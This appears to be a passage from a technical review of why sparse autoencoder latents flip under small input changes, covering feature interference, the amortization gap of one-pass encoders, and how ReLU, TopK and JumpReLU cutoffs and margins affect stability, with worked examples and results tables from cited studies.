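| Width of the narrow layer | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation of the two lists | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
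| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises as the layer narrows, which Stevinson and colleagues predicted. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rises less, from 0.34 to 0.61. The pattern also appears without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) makes the activations effectively lower-dimensional.

However, part of the correlation follows from the definitions. To a first approximation, a perturbation that moves the narrow layer by $\Delta h$ changes the score of class $c$ by $w_c^\top \Delta h$. Both lists are therefore projections onto the same class directions, and they will agree whenever $\Delta h$ points roughly along $w_t - w_s$. In two dimensions, $\Delta h$ has few other directions to point in.

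The last column is evidence against the idea that overlap between the class directions is the main cause of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because greater width improves accuracy on blurred or noisy images but barely improves accuracy under attack. That seems right, but the mean overlap also falls by four-fifths while the classifier remains almost as easy to fool. The attacks could be using overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment doesn't measure, or something else.

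Their preliminary test with sparse autoencoders looks at those earlier layers in the image encoder of a CLIP model, which matches images with text. They replaced one layer's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked whether the attack still worked. At layers 2, 5 and 8, accuracy stayed at 1–2% on attacked images and was 99% on clean ones. At layer 11, it was 11% and 86%. The latents therefore capture most of the change that misleads the classifier, so at least some of the changes in them reflect a real change in the model. Li and colleagues interpret their own attacks on language models differently.

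### Overlap and mistakes in the model

Interference between features can refer simply to overlap between their directions, or to errors that this overlap causes in the model's computation, for instance when a later layer responds as if an absent feature were present. Whether the overlap causes such errors depends on how the model uses the activation.

In the toy networks, interference in a feature's reading is also an error in the output, because the network's output is the reading. In larger models, interference can occur without causing an error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. Suppose two features almost always occur together and their directions overlap by 0.5. When both are present at strength 1, each gets a reading of 1.5, and the interference makes it clearer that both are present. The interference becomes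 harmful when the second feature occurs alone, because the first then gets a reading of 0.5 although it is absent. An edit that puts "mycelium" into a headline about job cuts could easily activate one feature without the other that usually accompanies it.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) provides some evidence that overlap matters inside language models. When researchers changed an activation along one feature's direction, the change also affected features with overlapping directions, and targeted changes were more reliable when the features interfered less. Because the researchers made these changes deliberately, the results don't measure how often overlap causes errors on ordinary text. The paper leaves open whether less overlap would also protect against adversarial attacks.

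Interference can flip a latent without affecting the model's output, because the encoder's projections of $h$ can pick up interference that the model cancels or doesn't use. So even if a language model's answers barely change under attack, this is not evidence against interference as the cause of the flips.

### From linear readers to latents

The toy networks and classifier heads in these studies read features by projecting the activation onto fixed directions, in some cases followed by a ReLU. A one-pass encoder computes its pre-activations with the same kind of projection, so interference should in principle affect its latents as it affects these networks and heads. The findings may not apply to other methods of reading features. Iterative inference can remove some interference, and the model's later layers may not read features as the encoder does.

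Shi and colleagues review a theorem that a linear readout needs a width that grows roughly with $k^2$ to recover every combination of $k$ active features accurately. Sparse optimisation with a suitable dictionary needs a width that grows roughly with $k$. With unknown constants set to one, 100 active features out of a million would require about 20,000 dimensions for the linear readout, compared with the roughly 920 mentioned earlier for sparse recovery. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, any linear readout could then be inaccurate for some combinations of features, even though the activation still determines the right code.

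To show that interference flips latents in a language model, one would have to break down the change in a latent's pre-activation between the two inputs:

$$a_j' - a_j = (v_j^\top w_j)\,\Delta f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (v_j^\top w_i)\,\Delta f_i + v_j^\top \Delta\xi$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change from one input to the other. Interference explains the flip if the feature's own value stays the same and the sum is large enough to move the score across the cutoff. But applying the formula requires the model's true features. Substituting the autoencoder's atoms and latents would make the test depend on the code whose errors are in question.

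Stevinson and colleagues could also adjust every input number slightly, which is ideal for adding up thousands of small overlaps, but someone attacking a language model through its text has to choose whole tokens. A new token may bring in a few dozen features at full strength. Nobody has measured whether an actual token attack more closely resembles the many small overlaps or the few dozen strong features. Sparse inference might correct the reading in the second case but not in the first.

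A final test would be to reduce the overlap, keep everything else the same and see whether flips become rarer. Gorton and Lewis point out that no method exists for controlling superposition in a real model. It can be controlled in a toy network, where one could train an autoencoder on the hidden layer, vary the overlap and count how often a latent flips while its feature keeps the same value. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues ran that experiment.

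## The amortization gap of a one-pass encoder

Interference disturbs every latent's score, but a flip is an encoder error only if better inference on the same activation and dictionary would have avoided it. The amortization gap measures how much better than the encoder such inference could do. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder always has a gap when features outnumber dimensions. Their theorem covers recovering exact latent values for every possible sparse code, whereas a flip depends only on whether one latent is zero on each of two inputs.

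### What the gap measures

For an activation $h$ and a dictionary $D$, let $L(z; h)$ be the sparse coding objective introduced earlier, and let $E(h)$ be the code that the encoder returns. The gap is

$$\text{gap}(h) = L(E(h); h) - \min_z L(z; h)$$

Mencattini and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense, for how much a suboptimal code worsens the objective. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use it for the difference in how accurately two methods recover the true code, including which features are active. In O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, any failure to recover the exact values counts as a gap. The term therefore covers a worse objective value, wrong latent values and the wrong set of active latents, and only the last of these bears directly on flips.

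The size of the gap in the objective does not determine whether the encoder activates the right latents. Suppose $h$ is a single atom at strength 1. An encoder that returns 1.1 for that atom's latent has the wrong value but the right support. If the encoder instead activates the latent of a second atom, whose cosine similarity with the first is 0.99, the objective rises by only 0.01, but both latents are in the wrong state. An encoder that returns exactly 1 for the correct latent also has a gap, because the sparsity penalty makes the optimal value slightly smaller. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the objective is 0.1 at the true value and 0.095 at 0.9.

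### The theorem and its proof

O'Neill and colleagues consider $n$ features stored in $d < n$ dimensions, with at most $k \ge 2$ active at once. They assume that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and that $d$ is at least $k \log(n/k)$, so sparse inference can recover the code from the activation, up to signs. They prove that a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot do this for every code.

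The proof is short if the features are non-negative and the encoder has no bias. The pre-activations are $a = W_{\text{enc}} D f = G f$, where $f$ is the vector of feature values and $G$ is an $n \times n$ matrix. The entry $G_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds to the pre-activation of latent $i$ when $f_j = 1$.

1. If feature $i$ is active alone at strength 1, latent $i$ must read 1, so $G_{ii} = 1$.
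2. If features $i$ and $j$ are both active at strength 1, their contributions add, and latent $i$ reads $1 + G_{ij}$. The correct value is still 1, so $G_{ij} = 0$.
3. Every pair of features is allowed, so all off-diagonal entries are zero and $G$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $n$.
4. But $G$ maps the features through only $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, which is less than $n$.

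The contradiction arises only when $k \ge 2$. When only one feature is active at a time, $G_{ij}$ can be negative, and the ReLU removes the false reading.

Adding a bias doesn't lower the rank of $G$. Step 2 still forces $G_{ij} = 0$, and latent $i$ stays off when only feature $j$ is active, so its bias $b_i$ can't be positive. The diagonal entry $G_{ii} = 1 - b_i$ is then at least 1, so $G$ still has rank $n$. The argument also works for TopK and JumpReLU encoders, because they also leave the surviving scores unchanged.

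### Three features in two dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three sources in two dimensions, at most two of them active. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the encoder is the transposed dictionary, each feature lowers the other two scores by half its strength.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the scores are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$. The first two values are half what they should be, so this is a failure under the theorem, but latents 1 and 2 are on and latent 3 is off, as they should be.

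If feature 2 has a strength of only 0.4, the scores are $(0.8, -0.1, -0.7)$, and latent 2 is off although its feature is present. Sparse coding with non-negative values and a small penalty would keep latent 2 on. The encoder can therefore cause a flip. When feature 1 rises from 0.7 to 1 and feature 2 stays at 0.4, the score of latent 2 drops from 0.05 to −0.1, and the latent turns off.

No choice of encoder weights would fix every such case. When at most two features are active, feature 1 is present throughout the two 120-degree wedges on either side of its direction, a total of 240 degrees. A one-pass latent with a fixed cutoff is on in a half-plane, which covers only 180 degrees.

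The rank argument extends to supports if features can be arbitrarily weak. Suppose feature $j$ is active and feature $i$ has a tiny strength $\varepsilon$. Latent $i$ must be on for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and off for $\varepsilon = 0$, so its score must equal the cutoff when feature $i$ is absent, whatever the strength of feature $j$. This requires $G_{ij} = 0$, which gives the same contradiction. A one-pass encoder with fixed cutoffs can therefore get every support right only if active features are never too weak compared with the others.

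### When one pass finds the right support

How weak is too weak depends on the coherence $\mu$. With the transposed dictionary, each active latent shifts any other latent's score by at most $\mu$ times its own value. Let the $k$ active values lie between $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$. An active latent receives interference from $k - 1$ others, so its score is at least $z_{\min} - (k-1)\mu z_{\max}$. An inactive latent receives interference from all $k$, so its score is at most $k\mu z_{\max}$. Some cutoff separates the two groups if the lowest possible active score exceeds the highest possible inactive one, which rearranges to

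$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac{z_{\min}}{\mu\, z_{\max}}\right)$$

*Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) gives this condition with an extra term for noise. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves a slightly stricter version for an encoder that keeps the $k$ largest scores. *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* replaces the single largest overlap with sums of the actual overlaps, which makes the condition easier to meet when only a few atoms are close together.

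The guarantee is weak for dictionaries of realistic size. For 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.015. At that coherence, the condition allows 33 active latents if their values are all equal, but only three if the largest value is ten times the smallest. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.1, which lowers the limit for equal values to five. If any two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the condition covers only codes with a single active latent.

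The encoder can find the right support even when the condition fails. It did so for two equally strong features in the example of three directions in the plane, which have a coherence of 0.5. More elaborate inference doesn't necessarily have a better guarantee. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (2014) discusses the condition $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$ for orthogonal matching pursuit, an iterative method. This is the same as the one-pass condition when all active values are equal.

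### Typical inputs

The coherence condition assumes that every overlap is as large as possible and pushes in the most harmful direction. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem is also a worst-case result. They say in an appendix that the theorem doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders succeed with high probability on random codes, because those proofs allow some codes to fail and often accept approximate values.

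*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) proves that a single thresholding step finds the right support with high probability when the active features form a random set, even if the atoms are slightly wrong. This holds even when the number of active features is almost proportional to the number of dimensions, far above the square-root limit from coherence.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives explicit constants for random dictionaries. For any one choice of active features with strengths of at most 1, and without noise, every reading of the transposed dictionary is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

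$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The required dimension grows in proportion to $k$, but the constants matter. If 100 of a million features are active, each at strength 1, a single cutoff can separate present from absent features when the error is below 0.5. The formula requires about 15,300 dimensions to guarantee an error that small with 99% probability.

The formula is for getting every latent right at once, but we can also estimate how many latents would be wrong in 4,096 dimensions. The interference on each score is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.16, the typical size calculated earlier. A cutoff of 0.5 would switch on nearly 700 absent features, because a million features could each score that high by chance. A cutoff of 0.7 would switch on only about four absent features and miss about three present ones. Vompa tested a similar normal approximation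 with up to 4,096 features and 24 active, and it closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

Xu and colleagues counted support errors in a smaller simulation with 128 atoms in 64 dimensions, where all active latents had the same value and the input had some noise. The encoder scored latents with the transposed dictionary and kept the $k$ largest scores. The table gives the average number of active latents that it missed and replaced with wrong ones.

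| Dictionary used by the encoder | 4 active | 8 active | 12 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 0.35 | 1.24 | 2.29 |
| Learned for one-pass encoding | 0.50 | 1.88 | 3.76 |
| Learned with K-SVD, a standard method | 0.72 | 3.90 | 7.43 |

Even with the true dictionary, one pass missed 9–19% of the active latents. Errors were much more common with the K-SVD dictionary, whose training used an iterative solver. Sparse autoencoders train the encoder and dictionary together, so training may favour dictionaries that suit a one-pass encoder. This would reduce encoder errors, but the resulting atoms might not match the model's features.

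### Separate encoder weights

Most sparse autoencoders learn separate encoder rows, which can avoid some of the interference. Suppose two features in a plane have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. An encoder row of $(1, -1/\sqrt3)$ has a dot product of 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second, so it reads the first feature exactly, without interference from the second.

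Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) construct an extreme example of this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one large shared vector to all the feature directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the encoder rows. The feature directions then almost coincide, but the readings remain accurate because the vector added to the feature directions barely overlaps with the encoder rows. A learned dictionary can therefore have a coherence near 1 and still allow accurate one-pass encoding.

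However, separate weights can make a latent less stable. If an atom has length 1 and its dot product with its encoder row is 1, the row's length is 1 divided by the cosine similarity between them. A row with a similarity of 0.1 to its atom therefore has length 10, so a change in the activation can move the score up to ten times as far as any change of the same size could with the transposed dictionary. If the change is unrelated to the features, the latent is more likely to flip.

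No choice of weights can avoid the rank limit. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of dimensions an encoder needs to get the support right for every combination of $k$ features that are each either 0 or 1. The bound holds for any encoder rows, any biases and any increasing activation function applied to each score separately.

The proof scales $G$ so that its diagonal entries are all 1. If there are too few dimensions, the low rank forces many off-diagonal entries to be large, and some latent has at least $2k$ other features that each change its score by more than $1/k$. At least $k$ of these change the score in the same direction. If they raise it, an input with only those $k$ features gives the latent a higher score than an input with only its own feature, so no cutoff can work for both inputs.

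### Linear and nonlinear dimension counts

The bound of Garg and colleagues is also the source of the earlier figure of 20,000 dimensions for linear recovery, against 920 for nonlinear recovery. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculated both for a million features with 100 active:

$$\text{nonlinear: } k \ln\frac nk = 100 \times 9.2 \approx 920$$

$$\text{linear: } \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac nk = \frac{10{,}000}{4.6} \times 9.2 \approx 20{,}000$$

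The linear figure is uncertain for another reason besides the unknown constant. Garg and colleagues' proof applies the rank argument to blocks of $n/(4k+1)$ features, or about 2,494 here. A block's rank can't exceed its size, so the proof can't show here that linear recovery needs more than about 2,494 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of a typical model.

Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in much sparser codes, with $k$ on the order of $\log n$. With 14 active features out of a million, the same formulas give about 830 dimensions for linear recovery and 160 for nonlinear recovery, both well within 4,096. The quadratic growth is a disadvantage of linear readouts as more features become active, but we can't tell from the formulas whether a language model is in the range where only nonlinear methods work.

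Both counts also apply to recovering every combination of features. Failure on a rare combination would matter to an attacker who could find a text that produces it, but it might hardly ever affect ordinary use.

### Experiments on synthetic data

O'Neill and colleagues measured the amortization gap in synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and exactly three active at a time. They compared one-pass encoders with multilayer encoders (networks with at least one hidden layer) and with sparse coding by gradient descent. To score each method, they matched each latent to a true feature and averaged the absolute correlations between them, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

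In the first experiment, the encoders learned to predict the true codes directly, without a dictionary. The widest multilayer encoder reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The difference was slightly larger in a bigger version with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. Because both encoders had the same training target, this is good evidence that the one-pass form itself limits accuracy.

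The multilayer encoder was nearly 10% better than the one-pass encoder when both were given the true dictionary and trained to reconstruct the activations. The best results came from starting with the one-pass code and optimising it further for each input. The comparison with the learned encoders isn't quite even, because their stated objective contains only reconstruction error, while the per-input optimisation also has a sparsity penalty. With more latents than dimensions, reconstruction error alone doesn't favour the sparse code.

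In the last experiment, the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary. Sparse coding beat the others by more than 10% on the codes. But optimising the codes for each input using the autoencoder's dictionary gave about the same correlation as using its encoder. The learned dictionary may therefore have limited accuracy more than the encoder did, which leaves open how much swapping the encoder alone would help. The training set also had only 1,024 samples.

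Correlation is only indirectly related to flips. It falls when values are wrong even if the right latents are active, and it can stay high if the errors affect only weak latents. Sparse coding also left many latents with tiny non-zero values, so nearly every latent was on if any non-zero value counted. The set of active latents therefore depended on where O'Neill and colleagues set an additional cutoff.

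### Interpretability on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. One was a standard ReLU autoencoder, one had an encoder with a hidden layer, and one was an iterative sparse coding method that took 100 steps per batch. For each method, GPT-4o described 500 randomly chosen latents, and a second instance used each description to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

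The median score for these predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. So a more powerful encoder can find latents that are easier to describe, despite the worry that it would find unnatural ones. The iterative method should have had the smallest amortization gap, but it scored no better than the one-pass encoder, which O'Neill and colleagues think was likely due to suboptimal training. The iterative method also had the highest reconstruction error of the three.

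Each method learned its own dictionary, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the encoder. The descriptions were also based on the ten tokens that activated each latent most strongly, so a latent could be easy to recognise from those tokens and still turn on and off erratically at weaker activations.

### Inaccurate and unstable encoders

None of these results measures flips, and an encoder can be inaccurate without causing them. In the three-feature example, suppose feature 1 has a strength of 1 and an edit changes feature 2 from 0.4 to 0.3. The encoder wrongly leaves latent 2 off both times, so there is no flip. An encoder error produces a flip only when the encoder is wrong about the latent on one input and right on the other.

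The average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the flip rate. Suppose edits never change a latent's state in the best code, but the encoder gets that state wrong on 3% of the original inputs and 3% of the edited ones. If the errors fall on the same inputs before and after editing, the latent never flips. If the errors are independent, it flips in 5.8% of pairs, and if they never coincide, in 6%. A better inference method could lower the error rate and still make latents flip more often if its remaining errors were less consistent. Testing this would require encoding pairs of similar inputs, but O'Neill and colleagues scored each input separately.

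## Activation thresholds in ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU encoders

In a one-pass encoder, a latent flips when its score crosses a cutoff. The cutoff is zero for ReLU, a learned number for JumpReLU, and usually the score of a competing latent for TopK. The distance between a score and its cutoff predicts well which latents will drop out when someone rewords a text, but it is much less informative about why the score moved.

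### Formulas, cutoffs and margins

Each function turns a score $a_j$ into a latent value $z_j$:

$$\text{ReLU:}\quad z_j = \max(a_j, 0)$$

$$\text{JumpReLU:}\quad z_j = a_j \ \text{ if } a_j > \theta_j, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{TopK:}\quad z_j = \max(a_j, 0) \ \text{ if } a_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores, otherwise } 0$$

JumpReLU has a separate threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output, so ordinary gradients can't train it. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses a substitute gradient that is non-zero only when a score lies within a narrow band around the threshold, so these borderline cases determine where the threshold ends up.

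BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the $b \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $b$ inputs, so some inputs get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. After training, a single threshold $\tau$ for all latents replaces this rule, as *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes. Otherwise, whether a latent is active on one text would depend on the other texts in the batch.

In all four cases, a latent is on when its score exceeds a cutoff $c_j$, and its margin is

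$$m_j = a_j - c_j$$

The cutoff is 0 for ReLU, $\theta_j$ for JumpReLU and $\tau$ for BatchTopK after training. For TopK, it is the $k$-th largest score among the other latents, or 0 if that score is negative. A latent flips when its margin, the score minus the cutoff, changes sign. With TopK the cutoff varies by input, so a latent can flip even when its own score stays the same.

If we lower each bias of a ReLU encoder by $\theta_j$, it turns on exactly the same latents as a JumpReLU encoder with thresholds $\theta_j$. Only the values differ, because ReLU returns the excess over the cutoff while JumpReLU returns the whole score. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies this as the main weakness of ReLU. In its example, the values are accurate only with a cutoff of zero, but the latent is then also on for half of the inputs that lack the feature. A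 higher cutoff removes most of these false readings but distorts the values. JumpReLU avoids this trade-off, but its latents jump from zero to at least $\theta_j$ when they turn on, whereas ReLU latents rise gradually from zero.

### Each encoder as one step of sparse coding

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that all three functions follow from a standard method for sparse coding, the proximal gradient method. Each step first moves the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, then applies a sparsity penalty $R$. With a step size of one and no bias, a step is

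$$u = z + D^\top(h - Dz), \qquad z^{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{v}\ \tfrac12\|v - u\|_2^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

If the method starts from $z = 0$, the first half gives $u = D^\top h$, the score of each atom under the transposed dictionary. The second half depends on the penalty. In each case below, the values can't be negative.

- If $R$ is the sum of the values, the result is $\max(u_j - \lambda, 0)$, a ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda$.
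- If $R$ counts the active latents, keeping $u_j$ costs $\lambda$ and setting it to zero costs $\tfrac12 u_j^2$. Keeping it is cheaper when $u_j > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, which gives a JumpReLU with that threshold.
- If $R$ only forbids more than $k$ active latents, the result is TopK.

A trained autoencoder replaces $D^\top$ and the constants with learned weights, biases and thresholds, so it has the form of such a step but is not exactly one.

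Because the step starts from zero, it scores each atom as if no other latent were active. A second step would subtract the active latents' contribution. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, features 1 and 2 had strengths of 1 and 0.4, and the scores were $(0.8, -0.1, -0.7)$, so ReLU leaves only latent 1 on. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the second step gives $u = (0.8,\ 0.3,\ -0.3)$, and latent 2 correctly turns on.

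If the atoms are perpendicular, the first step already gives the best code, so further steps change nothing. A JumpReLU encoder with the threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ then has no amortization gap, but its latents still flip when their scores cross the threshold. Exact sparse coding has thresholds too, so a flip at a threshold is not necessarily an encoder error.

### A worked example

Suppose five latents have the scores 2.00, 1.10, 1.05, 0.98 and 0.20. A small edit lowers the third score by 0.04 and raises the fourth by 0.04. A different edit raises only the last score, to 1.20. The table lists the latents that are on.

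| Encoder | Original scores | Third and fourth shift by 0.04 | Last score rises to 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 3$ | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| ReLU | all five | all five | all five |

The small edit flips two latents under TopK, one under JumpReLU and none under ReLU. The TopK margin of latent 3 is $1.05 - 0.98 = 0.07$. If the two scores move towards each other, they swap once each has shifted by more than half the margin, or 0.035. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a constructed case in which the smallest shift that changed the selection was also half the gap, 0.500.

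ReLU looks steadiest here only because all five scores are far above zero. A trained ReLU encoder needs negative biases to keep its codes sparse. If a bias lowered every score by 1.0, latent 4's score would go from −0.02 to 0.02 and the latent would flip, as it does under JumpReLU.

The second edit produces a flip specific to TopK. Latent 3 turns off, although its score is still 1.05, because latent 5 has taken its place. If the edit really added a feature, latent 5 should turn on, and latent 3 is lost only because TopK allows exactly three active latents on an input that needs four. This isn't interference in the sense used so far, because the edit did not change latent 3's score. With perpendicular atoms, it isn't an encoder error either, because the best code with at most three active latents would also drop latent 3.

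### Margins and paraphrases

Huang and colleagues explain their paraphrase results with margins. If a paraphrase changes an active latent's margin $m_j$ by $\eta_j$, the latent drops out exactly when $\eta_j < -m_j$. If paraphrases change all latents' margins by similar amounts, those with small margins should drop out most often.

The TopK results fit this, since nearly all the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out and almost none of the farthest did. Huang and colleagues also measured how often a latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed on. It did 73% of the time at layer 8 of GPT-2, their main setting, and 75–85% of the time at six other layers, compared with 50% by chance. But the drop-out rates they list for layer 8 imply about 90%, so the two results probably don't cover the same latents. The 73% figure may leave out the selected latents that were already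 off. In that case, margins would still predict drop-outs, but less strongly than the listed rates suggest.

A check on a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, from the Gemma Scope collection, covers 9,174 cases in which a latent was on for the original text. It therefore avoids the problem of selected latents that were already off.

| Margin on the original text | Dropped out | Mean margin before | Mean margin after |
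|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005–0.196 | 61.8% | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| 0.196–0.546 | 48.5% | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 0.546–1.411 | 28.6% | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 1.411–3.131 | 11.3% | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| 3.131–7.584 | 3.8% | 4.70 | 3.95 |
| 7.584–141.850 | 1.5% | 16.46 | 15.50 |

About 24% of the active latents dropped out, weighted by the number of cases in each row, and the margins fell on average in every row. If paraphrases pushed scores up as often as down, latents just above the threshold would drop out at most half the time, but 62% of them did. Selection could explain the difference, because the tally includes only latents that were on for the original, and some were on because that wording happened to raise their scores. The check doesn't count latents that were off for the original and on for a paraphrase. Starting from the paraphrases would show how many there are.

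### The number of active latents

Huang and colleagues tested what makes TopK latents unstable by training autoencoders with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. Rare latents stayed on in 57–59% of cases at all three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents). But the rate fell from 64.5% to 59.1% to 49.7% as $k$ rose from 32 to 64 to 128. Over the same range, the share of texts where the $k$-th and next-highest scores differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 27% to 54%. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, even though the latents became less stable.

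They conclude that a larger $k$ puts more latents near the cutoff. This is plausible, but a larger $k$ also admits weaker latents, which could lower average stability without making any individual latent less stable. Each autoencoder also learned its own dictionary, so the atoms changed along with the cutoff. Varying $k$ on one fixed dictionary would separate these effects.

### Training latents to stay on

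One possible fix is to penalise small gaps at the cutoff during training. In Huang and colleagues' test, this cut the share of texts with nearly tied scores at the cutoff from 54.0% to 26.8%. But the reconstruction error quadrupled, the share of latents that ever switched on fell from 97% to 73%, and rare latents stayed on in 43% of cases, down from 58%. Wider gaps alone therefore don't make latents steady. Whether a latent flips depends on the size of the margin relative to the change in scores. Multiplying all scores by ten makes every TopK margin ten times larger, but it also makes every change in scores ten times larger, so the same latents flip.

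Their own method, pairwise rank stabilization, targets the order of the scores. For each latent that is on for the original text, training adds a penalty unless its score on the paraphrase is clearly above the eight scores just below the cutoff. Rare latents then stayed on in 71% of cases on the texts used to choose the settings. On held-out texts, the rate rose from 46.7% to 55.5%. Reconstruction error, the share of latents in use, and the share of nearly tied texts barely changed. The rate rose by only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B.

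A control suggests that the method also makes rare latents less selective. In a separate measurement, the method raised the share of these latents that stayed on under a paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share that were also on for a paraphrase of unrelated text rose from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from latents being on more often. The 45.2% is surprisingly high, because these latents are on for at most 5% of single tokens. Averaging the activations over a whole text, as the study did, must greatly change when they switch on.

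### Adding noise to the scores

Paraphrases change the activation as well as the code. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model, adding random noise to the scores before selection. Each autoencoder had 2,048 latents, of which 256 should be active. Baker and Li then kept the activation fixed and encoded it twice with different noise.

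With the TopK encoder, the two codes shared 14–45% of their active latents, depending on the noise level. Two random selections would share 12.5%. (These figures are converted from the study's overlap measure to the one used earlier for attacks.) BatchTopK did slightly worse at nearly every noise level. In an ordinary TopK autoencoder trained without noise, the median gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one was 0.0001, while the weakest noise in the study had a standard deviation of 0.05.

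The experiment shows that the code can change a lot when nothing in the model has changed. It doesn't show how much ordinary edits affect the code, because the noise was hundreds of times larger than the typical gap and affected each latent independently. An edit changes the scores only through the activation, so latents with similar encoder rows have scores that change together. The experiment also allowed one latent in eight to be active, which makes near-ties far more common than in most sparse autoencoders.

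JumpReLU's selection was steadier, with its two codes sharing about 83% of their latents at the weakest noise level. A training penalty was meant to keep the number of active latents near 256, but the count fell to 122 and 203 under the two strongest noise levels and rose to 331 at the next level. Baker and Li attribute the shortfall to noise pushing scores below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. TopK avoids this drift because its count is fixed, but as the worked example showed, a fixed count makes the latents compete.

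### When the count is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the correct number of active latents is the average number of features present. In a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, autoencoders with 11 active latents recovered the features. With 18 active latents, some latents blended several features, and with five, all of them did. Training with five active latents favoured the blended dictionary because its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one.

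They also give a case with two perpendicular features and room for one active latent. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. The correct atoms leave an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first atom towards feature 2 reduces this to 0.15, and using one atom for feature 1 and another that points halfway between the two features reduces it to zero. But with this last dictionary, removing feature 2 from an input with both features turns off the blended latent and turns on latent 1, although feature 1 was present throughout. The cutoff works as designed, and the flip happens because training blended the atom to compensate for allowing too few active latents.

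As the number of active latents rises, the single BatchTopK threshold falls, while the JumpReLU thresholds rise and spread further apart. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right number at about 200–250, and they found that most public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents. At 750, the BatchTopK threshold appeared to be too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU autoencoders performed better at high numbers, probably because each latent can have its own threshold.

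The estimate of 200–250 is indirect. It relies on how much the atoms overlap, which barely changes over a wide range of $k$, and on how well small groups of latents predict known properties of texts. Still, the result complicates the case for a smaller $k$, which may make the latents more stable but also make more of them blend features.

### What a small margin shows

A small margin makes a latent easy to flip, but it doesn't show why the score changed. In the worked example, latent 3's score fell by 0.04. Its feature could have weakened by that amount, as might happen when "furious" becomes "annoyed". Or its feature could be unchanged, while another feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the encoder row weakened by 0.4. The margins before and after the edit are the same in both cases. Under TopK, the latent could also have flipped because a change in another latent's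 score moved the cutoff.

The margin can also be small because the feature is only faintly present, interference has lowered the latent's score, or the atom covers only part of the feature. Moving the threshold doesn't necessarily help. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.9 instead of 1.0, latent 4 would have stayed on throughout the example, but latents with scores near 0.9 would then be at risk of flipping. A better threshold lies where few scores fall, between the scores a latent gets when its feature is present and those it gets when the feature is absent. If interference spreads the two groups so much that they overlap, there is no such gap, and any threshold will have scores close to it.

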